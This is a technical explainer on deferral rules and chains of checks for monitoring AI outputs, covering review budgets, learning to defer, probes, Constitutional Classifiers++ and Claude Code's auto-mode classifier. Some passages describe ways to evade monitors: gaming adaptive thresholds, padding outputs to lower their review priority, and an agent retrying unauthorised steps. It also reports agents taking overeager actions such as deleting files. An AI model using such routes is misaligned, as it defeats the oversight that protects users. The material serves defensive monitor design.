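Chow's rule with a price compares p with fixed limits, so it depends on the score being a true probability near those limits. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. Suppose the fast score gives the outputs in band B a 0.3% chance of being harmful when the true figure is 3.3%. All 1,500 then fall below the 0.5% limit and the system releases them, doubling the number of unreviewed harmful outputs from 50 a day to 100.

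Errors like this are likely in monitoring. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine language models built to screen prompts and answers. The models tended to be overconfident, and their scores were badly miscalibrated under jailbreak attacks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

Recalibration rescales the scores to match the frequencies observed in labelled data. This helps a rule that uses a price, but it doesn't help an operator who simply sends the highest-scoring 2% if the outputs stay in the same order. In experiments on images, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that the most common form of recalibration made the probabilities more accurate but barely changed the quality of selection. Averaging five separately trained networks improved selection the most,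 because it changed the order. Sorting scores into a few bins can make selection worse, because the choice within a bin becomes random, as it is in band C.

Some harmful outputs get scores typical of harmless ones. Band D contains 20 of them among 90,000 outputs, so a reviewer would read an average of 4,500 outputs to find each one, and no threshold that fits the review budget would include them. These confident errors become more common when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot found that as test images moved further from the training images, abstaining on low-confidence cases no longer separated out the easy ones.

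An imperfect ranking can still be useful for moderation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied a full day of public tweets from September 2022, of which about 0.29% were hateful. No score threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Roughly one in 22 tweets in that top slice was hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Staffing also limited the benefit. In a simulation with the moderator numbers that Twitter had reported, reviewing top-ranked tweets first prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hate.

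The quality of a score also depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a score obtained by asking a model to check its own answer. With one seven-billion-parameter model answering 80% of the questions, the error rate on a science test was 27.1% using this score and 36.9% using a score based on the answer's average likelihood. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the gap was smaller, at 39.5% versus 44.4%, and another simple likelihood score had a lower error rate than either.

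### Most uncertain or most likely harmful

Reviewers can check the outputs with the highest p or the most uncertain ones, with p closest to 50%. The better choice depends on what happens to the outputs they don't review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared the two orders for toxic comments. Ranking by uncertainty gave better overall results at every review budget they tried. But their system acted on its own prediction for every unreviewed comment, so it could handle obviously toxic comments without a reviewer.

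The service in the running example releases whatever nobody reviews. Suppose it has one free reviewer and two outputs, one with a 95% chance of being harmful and one with a 40% chance. At the earlier prices, releasing the first would cost $190 on average and releasing the second $80, so the reviewer should take the first. If the system could also block outputs on the score alone, blocking the first would cost $1 on average and blocking the second $12. Blocking is cheaper than releasing for both, so the reviewer should then take the second. Ranking by closeness to 50% is correct only when the system can both release and block on the score alone and the two errors cost the same.

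The rarity of harm also affects how well ranking by toxicity works. Kivlichan and colleagues also counted how many of the reviewed comments the model would have got wrong. Ranking by toxicity found more of these errors than ranking by uncertainty only once moderators reviewed a large enough share of comments. That share was smaller on news sites, where 2.5% of comments were toxic, than on Wikipedia discussion pages, where 9.6% were.

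### Ranking a batch or setting a threshold on a stream

To use a review budget exactly, the operator can rank a day's outputs by score and send the top 2,400 for review. But an output produced just after midnight would wait almost 24 hours to be ranked, long past most deadlines.

Smaller batches shorten the wait but split the review budget into small pieces. If the service ranks its outputs every ten minutes, each batch contains about 694 outputs and the reviewers can check 16 or 17 of them. If an attack puts 60 harmful outputs into one batch, at least 43 go out unreviewed, however good the score is, while in the next batch the reviewers may read only harmless text.

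A fixed threshold lets the system decide on each output as it arrives and applies the same standard at every hour. All 60 harmful outputs would go to review if they scored above it. However, the number of deferrals is no longer fixed, so the reviewers may face a queue.

To defer 2.4% of outputs, the operator can set the threshold at the score that 2.4% of a recent sample exceeded, which requires no labels. The sample should not come from the score's training data. When Geifman and El-Yaniv used training images to set a confidence threshold for 75% coverage, coverage on new images was only 64%. A monitor has little room for such errors. If coverage in the running example were 97% instead of 98%, the service would defer 3,000 outputs a day instead of 2,000, more than the reviewers can handle. With an 11-point shortfall, it would defer 13,000 a day.

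A threshold tuned on one system sometimes works on another. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) describes a guard that checks selected parts of a video while a model generates it. By human judgement, an unguarded generator released 48.6 frames after harmful content began. Checking at random reduced this to 39.1 frames, and letting the guard choose what to check reduced it to 3.1 with about the same number of checks. With the same threshold, the guard also reduced the number from about 51 frames to 2.4 on a generator it hadn't been tuned for. But the trivia selector failed on a second set of questions, so an operator can't assume that a threshold will work on a new system.

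A compromise is to compare each output with a threshold on arrival and recompute the threshold every hour from the previous day's scores. This keeps the average number of deferrals near the budget as scores drift, but an attacker can exploit it. Suppose someone prompts the service to produce 2,400 harmless outputs that all score higher than anything in band A. Once the previous day's scores include these outputs, they take up nearly the whole allowance, and the threshold rises above almost all of bands A and B. If those bands contain the usual 150 harmful outputs the next day, the system releases nearly all of them unreviewed.

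## Choosing outputs by what the slower check would change

Chow's rule defers an output when the fast decision is likely to be wrong, but a review is useful only if the reviewer is likely to do better. Suppose some outputs contain code in a language that few reviewers know, and reviewers catch only 10% of the harmful ones. If such an output has a 20% chance of being harmful, reviewing it has a 2% chance of stopping harm. Suppose also that reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs written in plain English. Reviewing a plain-English output with a 5% chance of being harmful has a 4.5% chance of stopping harm, so the reviewer should read it first, even though it is much less likely to be harmful.

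Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced, accounts for this difference by sending an output to review only when the review is worth the resources it uses.

### The optimal rule

Assume for now that all errors are equally serious. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when deferral is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the slower check is at least as likely to be right about an input as the classifier is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* adds a cost c for each deferral, measured in errors. The system should then defer when

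chance that the slower check is right − chance that the fast decision is right > c

Suppose c is 0.1. If the fast decision has a 60% chance of being right and the slower check has a 90% chance, the system should defer. If both have a 50% chance, it should not defer, even though the classifier is less certain than in the first case. When the slower check is always right, the condition becomes Chow's rule. Making the wrong choice about whether to defer increases the expected loss by the difference between the two sides of the inequality, so mistakes near the break-even point do little damage.

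A monitor also has to weigh missed harm against false alarms. Let p be the chance that an output is harmful, s the chance that a reviewer would catch it if it is, and f the chance that a reviewer would block it if it is harmless. As before, a missed harm costs H and a false alarm costs F. If the system releases whatever nobody reviews, the value of a review before paying for the reviewer's time is

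psH − (1 − p)fF

With H at $200, F at $20 and a catch rate of 80%, the bands in the running example have these values:

| Band | Value of a review if reviewers never block harmless outputs | Value if they block 3% of harmless outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | $32.00 | $31.52 |
| B | $5.33 | $4.75 |
| C | $0.60 | $0.00 |
| D | $0.04 | −$0.56 |

A review costs $1, so the service should defer bands A and B and release the rest, as it already does. The team can also do 400 more reviews a day at no extra cost. Spending those reviews on band C would do more good than harm only if reviewers wrongly block fewer than about 3% of harmless outputs.

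The value of a review also depends on what would happen without it. If the system would otherwise block an output in band A, the expected cost without review is $16 instead of $40. A reviewer who misses a fifth of the harm and never blocks harmless outputs reduces that to $8, so the review is worth $8 rather than $32.

### When a confidence score is enough

A rule that uses only the classifier's confidence can still be optimal. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* proves that this happens when ranking inputs by the classifier's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the slower check. The two orders always match if the slower check is equally accurate on every input. In the running example, an operator would have no reason to replace the fast score if reviewers caught 80% of every kind of harm, were equally likely to wrongly block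 every kind of harmless output, and spent the same time on each output.

The paper identifies three situations in which ranking by confidence can fail, and tests them on images. In one, the slower check is a specialist. The researchers paired a small general classifier with a larger one trained on every dog picture but only a few percent of the other pictures. Ranking by confidence sent the larger model many non-dog pictures, on which it was often worse than the smaller one. The same problem would arise if malware analysts were asked to review chemistry answers.

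Confidence rules also work poorly when labels are noisy. When the researchers gave random labels to the training images in some classes, neither model could do better than chance on those classes. The smaller model was very unsure about them, so a confidence rule used much of its budget sending them to the larger model, which couldn't help. In moderation, the equivalent is a vague policy on which reviewers disagree as often as they agree. Cases under such a policy look uncertain, but another opinion adds little.

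Confidence can also fail when the data change after training. The researchers trained both models on data in which some classes had 500 images and others only 50, then tested them on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but a confidence rule could not take advantage of this.

In all three situations, a small network improved accuracy at many deferral rates by using the first model's probabilities to predict where the larger model would do better. It gained little or nothing with ordinary data and a generally capable larger model. In one dog-specialist test, even a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units overfit, learning patterns in its training data that did not carry over to new images. A learned rule also can't help if the fast model's computations contain no information about where the slower check goes wrong.

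Before building anything, an operator can compare reviewers' catch rates, false-positive rates and reviewing times across the main kinds of output. If these are similar, ranking by the fast score is probably good enough. If reviewers catch 95% of the problems in one kind of output and 30% in another, ranking by the value of review will give a noticeably different order.

### Value per reviewing minute

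Reviews also differ in length, and a review budget is often set in minutes. In that case, the operator should rank outputs by the value of review divided by the expected reviewing time, and work down the list until the minutes run out.

An output with a 3% chance of being harmful that needs a 1-minute review should go before one with a 10% chance that needs 12 minutes, if severity and catch rate are equal and false alarms are negligible. Twelve minutes spent reviewing outputs of the first kind would cover 0.36 harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.10 for the single long review. The order would reverse only if the harm from the second output were more than 3.6 times as severe.

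The swap argument for a score threshold also applies to minutes, because replacing a minute worth $1 with one worth $2 increases the total. Reviews come in whole units, so the last one may not fit in the remaining time, but this hardly matters when a day has thousands of reviews.

The cut-off in this ranking sets the minimum benefit per minute that a review must offer, just as a cap on deferrals sets a minimum benefit per deferral. An operator who knows only how many minutes are available can find this minimum by working down the ranking until the minutes run out.

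Suppose illness in the running example cuts reviewing time from 7,200 to 3,600 minutes a day. Half the outputs in band B take 1 minute to review and half take 5, and each half contains 25 harmful outputs. Band A uses 1,500 minutes, which leaves 2,100 for band B. If reviewers took band B in random order, they would review about 700 outputs and reach 23 harmful ones. If they took the short outputs first, they would review all 750 of those and then 270 long ones, reaching 34 harmful outputs.

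The last minute of review time would go to a long output in band B, where a review is worth $5.33, or $1.07 a minute if reviewers never block harmless outputs. A reviewer costs 33 cents a minute at $20 an hour, so the operator should bring in more staff. With five reviewers on duty around the clock again, the last minutes would go to band C and be worth about 20 cents each, so keeping a sixth on duty at all hours would cost more than it saved.

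If the operator ranks outputs by the minute, an attacker can lower a harmful answer's priority by padding it. Padding that increases the reading time from 1 minute to 12 divides the priority by 12. Where padding is a risk, the operator could reserve some review time for long outputs or refuse to release outputs above a certain length without review. The operator also needs to estimate review times in advance, and long experience with one kind of output may not help much in estimating times for a new kind.

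### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

The optimal rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows, so a system has to learn it from examples. The error count is a poor training signal because it changes in jumps as a model's parameters change. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother substitute for the error count. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it would produce the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

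Madras and colleagues trained the classifier with a loss that combined its own errors with those of the later decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this loss was not consistent, and proposed one that was. Their method treats "defer" as an additional label. For each training example, the loss rewards the model for giving probability to the true label. If the slower check was right on that example, it also rewards the model for giving probability to "defer":

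loss = −log(probability of the true label) − [1 if the slower check was right, otherwise 0] × log(probability of "defer")

Suppose an output has a 70% probability of being harmless, and a reviewer would be right about it 90% of the time. A perfectly trained model would assign probabilities to "harmless", "harmful" and "defer" in proportion to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the highest probability, so the model defers, as the optimal rule requires.

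The resulting numbers are less suitable for ranking outputs under a review budget. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) found that this method does not give calibrated probabilities that the slower check is right, and may not even give valid probabilities. It proposes training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for deferral. A badly calibrated model can still choose correctly whether to defer, but an operator who can't do every worthwhile review also needs to know how much each one would help.

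Joint training has an advantage when the classifier is small. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups, the larger of which the slower check handles perfectly. A simple classifier can separate the labels in the smaller group, but not in both groups at once. If it is trained on all the data, it tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. Joint training lets it leave the larger group to the slower check and concentrate on the smaller one.

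But in that example the system defers at least half of all inputs. With a review budget of 2.4%, the system has to rely on the fast score for nearly every input, so the score can specialise far less. Joint training should therefore help much less for most monitors that rely on human reviewers.

Finding a good pair of classifier and deferral rule can also be computationally hard. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest version, in which the classifier and the deferral rule each compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. They showed that even when some such pair makes no errors in combination with the human, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt.

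The proof assumes a human who always answers "no". The system can then answer "yes" only when the deferral rule leaves the case to the classifier and the classifier outputs "yes". Finding the pair therefore means finding two linear boundaries that must both hold, which researchers already knew was hard. Without deferral, the task is to find one perfect linear boundary, which is easy.

The result concerns the worst case, and the paper offers two ways to deal with it. One is an exact method that solves the problem with a commercial optimisation program. It works for moderately large data sets and lets the operator cap the share of cases sent to people. The other is a new surrogate loss that recovers a perfect pair if one exists and training minimises the loss. Fixing the classifier in advance also avoids the joint search, although that classifier with its best deferral rule may perform worse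 than the best pair.

### Adding a deferral rule to a fixed model

Most operators already have a fast score and don't want to retrain it, which is one reason to train the deferral rule afterwards. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found another in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. When each deferral carries a fixed penalty, the losses used to train the classifier and deferral rule together can make the classifier worse.

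The cause is a term in the loss that rewards the classifier for giving some probability to every label, including wrong ones. On inputs where the slower check is wrong, this term divides the gap between the right label and its competitors by 1 + Lc, where L is the number of labels and c is the fixed cost. With 100 labels and a cost of 0.1, the gap shrinks to an eleventh, and a model trained on limited data easily confuses the labels. In an experiment with 100 kinds of image, accuracy on the training data fell significantly as the cost rose. With only two labels, harmful and harmless, a cost of 0.1 divides the gap by 1.2, so the problem matters more for classifiers with many labels than for a simple harm score.

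Narasimhan and colleagues propose two remedies. An operator can train a system with no penalty for deferral, estimate the chance that each decision-maker is wrong, and subtract the penalty only when the system runs. The penalty can then change without retraining, which is useful if review time is scarcer on a busy day. Alternatively, the operator can freeze the classifier and train only the deferral score, giving more weight to examples on which the choice matters more. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) derives more losses for fixed models. One version yields Chow's rule, and another accounts for the slower check's performance.

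### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

Pona and colleagues apply learning to defer directly to safety monitoring. In Calibrate-Then-Delegate, a probe scores how likely each input is to be high-stakes, meaning it could lead to an unsafe interaction. A second probe, the delegation-value probe, uses the same internal activations to predict how much a larger model would improve on that score.

Its training target is the probability the larger model gives the true label minus the probability the safety probe gives it. If the true label is "high-stakes" and the safety probe gives it 30% while the larger model gives it 90%, the target is 0.6. A negative target means the larger model would make the score worse. Calculating the target requires the true label and the larger model's answer, which are available in training but not when a new input arrives, so the probe trained on this target has to predict it.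 The system calls the larger model when the prediction exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold with Learn-then-Test, a procedure for certifying a limit from labelled data.

Two inputs from the paper show how this differs from deferring uncertain cases. The safety probe correctly scored a radiology report on a wrist as low-stakes, at 0.051, but the larger model wrongly gave it a score of almost 1. A rule that deferred uncertain cases, meaning those whose scores ranked near the middle of all the scores, sent the report to the larger model and would have made the result worse. The safety probe also confidently but wrongly scored a conversation about damaging someone's car as low-stakes, and the uncertainty rule did not send it to the larger model. The delegation-value probe correctly sent only the car conversation to the larger model.

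The researchers tested the method on four data sets covering online harm, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and software tool use. They trained the delegation-value probe on 1,380 examples and used another 1,586 to set thresholds and measure results. Both probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. The strong second model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, was much better than the safety probe. The weak one was the same Llama model answering normally, and was often worse than the probe.

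They measured accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes input scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 50% is no better than chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. The comparison method sent a fixed number of the most uncertain inputs in each batch to the slower check.

| Second model | Gain in AUROC at a 35% budget | Gain in accuracy at a 35% budget |
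|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Weak | 4.4 points | 6.6 points |

With the strong model, nearly all of the gain came from choosing better inputs rather than from using a threshold. Changing only the ranking, with batches kept fixed, still raised AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by 2.8. Calibrate-Then-Delegate also replaced the probe's score with the larger model's, while the uncertainty method averaged the two. Its advantage remained at low and moderate budgets when both methods used the same rule for combining scores.

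Using the whole review budget can lower accuracy because some calls replace a right answer with a wrong one. A method that must call the weak model on every input is only as accurate as the weak model alone, which is less accurate than the probe. Better ranking delays this loss of accuracy but can't prevent it if the system has to use its full quota. Even when the budget allowed calls on 80% of inputs, Calibrate-Then-Delegate called the weak model on only about 35% and was more accurate than the uncertainty method, which used all 80%.

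Even a weak second model was useful when Calibrate-Then-Delegate selected its inputs. It did worse than the probe on average in all four data sets, but better on average on the inputs selected from each at a 20% budget. The result for clinical notes was fragile, since the average gain on the selected inputs was negative in one of three training runs.

The delegation-value probe achieved this with fairly rough predictions. Their rank correlation with the true values was 0.33 for the strong model and 0.57 for the weak one (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order), so a better predictor could gain more.

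These results don't carry over directly to most monitoring. High-stakes and low-stakes inputs were equally common in the tests, and the smallest budget was 5%. When harm is as rare as in the running example, a small accuracy gain is weak evidence that less harm is missed. The training target also weights both kinds of error equally and rewards improving a score even when the decision stays the same.

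A service with a fixed threshold might prefer a target that counts only corrected decisions. Pona and colleagues tried this with the weak model at a 50% budget, and it did worse than the finer target by 2.6 points on AUROC and 3.8 points on accuracy. The finer target seems to make it easier to learn a better ranking. A sensible next test for a monitor would be to keep the finer target and weight harmful examples more heavily.

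### What the training data cost

To learn where a reviewer would help, the system needs the reviewer's answer and the true label for the same output. These must come from separate judgements, or the reviewer would always appear to be right. In an X-ray example, Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the true label and another radiologist's reading as the human decision, which requires at least four readings for every training example.

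In the running example, a random sample of 4,000 outputs would contain about 8 harmful ones, far too few to learn which kinds reviewers miss. The 4,000 outputs deferred over two days contain 300 harmful ones, and all 4,000 have already been reviewed once. Reviewing each of them three more times would take 12,000 reviews, or 30 days of the team's spare capacity. Even then, the team would learn nothing about how well reviewers handle outputs in bands C and D.

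If the slower check is a language model, its answers are much easier to collect, but the number needed still grows with the number of models. Standard training asks every available model or person about every example. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) instead pick one model or person at random for each example and ask it with a probability that is higher when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree more about the choice. Answers that had a low chance of being collected get more weight, so the sample still represents the whole.

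The method reached similar accuracy on ten data sets with less than 40% of the usual number of questions. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per example, which halves the number of questions when there are two experts. Skipping uninformative examples then removed 20% to 30% of the remaining questions. An operator with a single slower check would get only this second reduction. The experiments used simulated experts, each always right about one class and guessing on the others, and assumed that the true labels were already known. Getting those labels may be the largest expense for a monitor with human reviewers.

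The operator may also pay for information that helps the reviewer, such as a search of the user's earlier requests. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose both a decision-maker and the information to give them. The information is worth buying when it lowers the expected loss by more than its price. For the same spending on information during training, buying part of it for many examples usually gave better results than buying all of it for fewer.

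### When one choice is nearly always right

In the running example, releasing an output without review is the right choice 98% of the time, so a deferral rule trained on such data can do well on average by never deferring. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) study this problem for systems that choose among several models, one of which is best for most inputs. They address the rarity of inputs that suit a particular model, which differs from the rarity of a label such as "harmful".

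Their method, MILD, changes the surrogate loss so that the system needs more confidence before it chooses the model it usually chooses. They tested it on mathematics and history questions with three language models of different sizes, and used 4,000 questions to train the system that chose between the models. The largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of questions. An earlier method sent it 99.6% of them, while MILD sent it 83.3%. But the average loss fell only from 0.438 to 0.425, well within the variation between runs, so dividing the questions better did not clearly improve accuracy.

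The benefit was clearer when larger models cost more to use. The largest model was then the best choice for 31.2% of questions. MILD used it for 17.9%, while the earlier method never used it, and the combined cost of errors and computing fell from 0.928 to 0.813. In the most unbalanced test, smaller models were the better choice for 5% of questions. MILD sent them 5.4% of questions, while the earlier method sent them none.

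A monitor that should defer 2% of its outputs has even more unbalanced training data, with few harmful examples to learn from. An operator who trains a deferral rule should therefore compare the rule's deferral rate with the review budget and count the harmful outputs it sends for review.

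## Chaining automatic checks of rising cost

The five reviewers in the running example can't read band C, which contains 8,000 outputs a day, 30 of them harmful. A language model could read the band and pass only the suspicious outputs to the reviewers. The fast score, the language model and the reviewers would then form a cascade of three checks. An extra check changes both the system's cost and which mistakes it makes.

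### What a chain costs

In a chain of two checks, every output goes through the first and a share e goes on to the second. If the checks cost c₁ and c₂ per output, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses this formula for chains of language models that answer questions. The chain costs less than running the second check on every output when e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. If the first check costs a third as much as the second, the chain saves money when it escalates fewer than two thirds of outputs.

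*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of classifiers at Anthropic in which the first costs about a third as much to run as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. The average cost is therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that average. Halving the escalated share would lower the average only to 0.38, while halving the cost of the first classifier would lower it to 0.27.

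Probes make good first checks because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A separate model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token. With so little computation spent on the first check, the chain's total computation depends almost entirely on the share of outputs that the first check escalates.

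Delays add up too, because an escalated output waits for both checks.

### Checks that can only clear a flag

In the simplest chain, the second check looks only at what the first one flagged, and either confirms the flag or clears the output. The system stops a harmful output only if both checks flag it, so the catch rates multiply:

catch rate of the chain = s₁ × s₂

The false-positive rates multiply in the same way. Each additional check of this kind therefore reduces false alarms and adds misses.

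Here s₂ is the second check's catch rate on harmful outputs that the first check flagged, which can differ from its catch rate on all harmful outputs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns against the corresponding mistake of estimating a cascade's answer quality from each model's average over all questions. Suppose two checks each catch 90% of all harmful outputs. The chain catches only the harmful outputs that both flag, so it can't catch more than either check would alone. It catches 81% if their misses are unrelated, 90% if they miss the same outputs, and 80% if they never miss the same one.

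The effect of an extra check in the running example depends on where the operator puts it. Suppose a language model catches 90% of the harmful outputs it checks and flags 3% of the harmless ones, and reviewers still catch 80% of the harmful outputs they receive.

| What the language model reads | Outputs it reads a day | Human reviews a day | Harmful outputs missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2,000 | 80 |
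| Bands A and B, before the reviewers | 2,000 | 190 | 92 |
| Bands A, B and C, before the reviewers | 10,000 | 457 | 70 |
| Band C only, with A and B going straight to reviewers | 8,000 | 2,266 | 58 |

In the second row, the language model cuts the reviewers' work by nine tenths, but the service misses 12 more harmful outputs a day. In the last row, the model only adds outputs to the reviewers' list, and the number of missed harmful outputs falls to 58. Having reviewers read band C themselves would lower it to 56, but would require at least 21 reviewers on duty.

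The 90% catch rate is probably too high for band C, since the fast score was already wrong about the harmful outputs there. If the language model caught only half of them, the service would miss 68 a day. That is still better than 80, because the language model here can't clear anything that reviewers would otherwise have seen.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of a chain that can only clear flags. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and over time some stop paying attention to what they approve. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes an alternative in which classifiers handle the approvals.

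Many actions never reach the classifier. The system allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. The first stage outputs a single yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing of the prompt, so most of the extra computation is the reasoning.

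| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one the agent takes to help but without the user's authorisation, such as deleting files that seemed to be in the way. The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager actions the first stage correctly flagged.

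This is a good trade under most assumptions about cost. If these rates applied to the 100,000 outputs in the running example, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 harmless outputs from being blocked each day and let through about 21 more harmful ones. The first stage alone would be better only if a missed harm cost more than about 390 times as much as a false alarm. At the prices used earlier, $200 for a missed harm and $20 for a false alarm, it costs ten times as much.

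The 17% figure is uncertain because it corresponds to about nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

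The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval, and removes tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the overeager cases.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the decision, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Being able to retry matters in long jobs, where false alarms add up. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and the classifier checks every action, a 0.4% false-positive rate means a wrongful block about every 42 minutes. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the job if no user is present. At the same pace, false alarms alone would reach the 20-block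 limit in about 14 hours.

The limit on consecutive blocks also restricts how often an agent can retry. If an agent tried the same unauthorised step three times and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance of at least one passing. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower, but the miss rate for a single action still understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

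Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise turn off approval altogether, but does not consider it a replacement for careful human review where mistakes would be very damaging.

### Escalating only the middle range

A second check can decide only the outputs that the first check scores in the middle range, as in Google's system for Gemini. A confident flag from the first check then takes effect at once, so fewer harmful outputs get through.

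Suppose the fast score puts 70% of harmful outputs above the high threshold, 25% in the middle and 5% below the low one, and the second check catches 90% of the harmful outputs it receives. A chain that sent everything above the low threshold to the second check would catch 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% of harmful outputs. With two thresholds, the system catches 70% outright and another 22.5% through the second check, or 92.5% in total. But it also blocks every harmless output above the high threshold without a second check. If 0.1% of harmless outputs scored that high, it would block 100 of them a day. The fast score in the running example is much less precise than this.

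Kramár and colleagues measured Google's system with a weighted error rate that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. Their chosen probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, but the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run. A cascade of the two could achieve a lower error rate than Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost.

To find the thresholds, they begin with a system that sends every prompt to the language model. They then move prompts to the probe from the two ends of its ranking, where it is most confident. At each step they choose the end that adds less error per language-model call saved. Some steps lower the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. For example, the probe missed a smaller share of known jailbreaks than Flash did, though it missed about twice as large a share of the multi-turn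 attacks.

If the operator has a fixed computing budget, the best policy may be to choose at random between two pairs of thresholds. The setting with the lowest error never needs this random choice, which is an advantage in a security system because an attacker could exploit the randomness by trying repeatedly.

The size of the saving is somewhat unclear. The paper reports that the lowest-error setting sends 8% of prompts to Flash, but an appendix gives about 3%. A cost of one fiftieth would correspond to about 2% if all prompts were equally long. Any of these shares would cut the cost more than tenfold.

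The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence, because the error bars are wide and the ranking depends on how much a miss counts. Under an earlier weighting, in which misses counted a fifth as much, the probe did better than Flash, scoring 0.88% to Flash's 1.32%. An operator would need to repeat the comparison with weights that reflect how much a miss matters in its own setting. Paying for a stronger second check doesn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs more than Flash, but cascades with Flash did better at every level of spending.

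### Averaging the two scores

The system can combine the scores from both checks instead of letting the second overrule the first. A strong warning from one check then counts even if the other's score is mildly reassuring. This works best when the two checks make different mistakes.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested averaging on conversations that could lead to significant harm in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, using synthetic conversations, and tested them on six other data sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to act alone, but the probe used about a millionth of the compute of the language models it roughly matched.

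Their cascade sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. It usually matched the language model's performance at a third to half of the cost. Consulting one fine-tuned model on 40% of cases worked as well as consulting it on all of them. Averaging helped even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different errors. It did not improve on the strongest language model's best result.

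Choosing the cases closest to the median score suits those data sets because half their examples were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the two groups. In a service where 0.2% of outputs are harmful, the median output is obviously harmless. In the running example, the 2,000 outputs closest to the median would all come from band D and include a harmful one less than once every two days. An operator whose service rarely produces harmful outputs can keep the averaging but should escalate from the top of the ranking.

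### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built a system to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It combines a probe that adds almost no compute, escalation of the most suspicious cases, and averaging. They compared four designs. The oldest uses one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer in isolation. The second uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation. The third is the pair of classifiers described above. In the fourth, a probe monitors every conversation as the model writes and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model.

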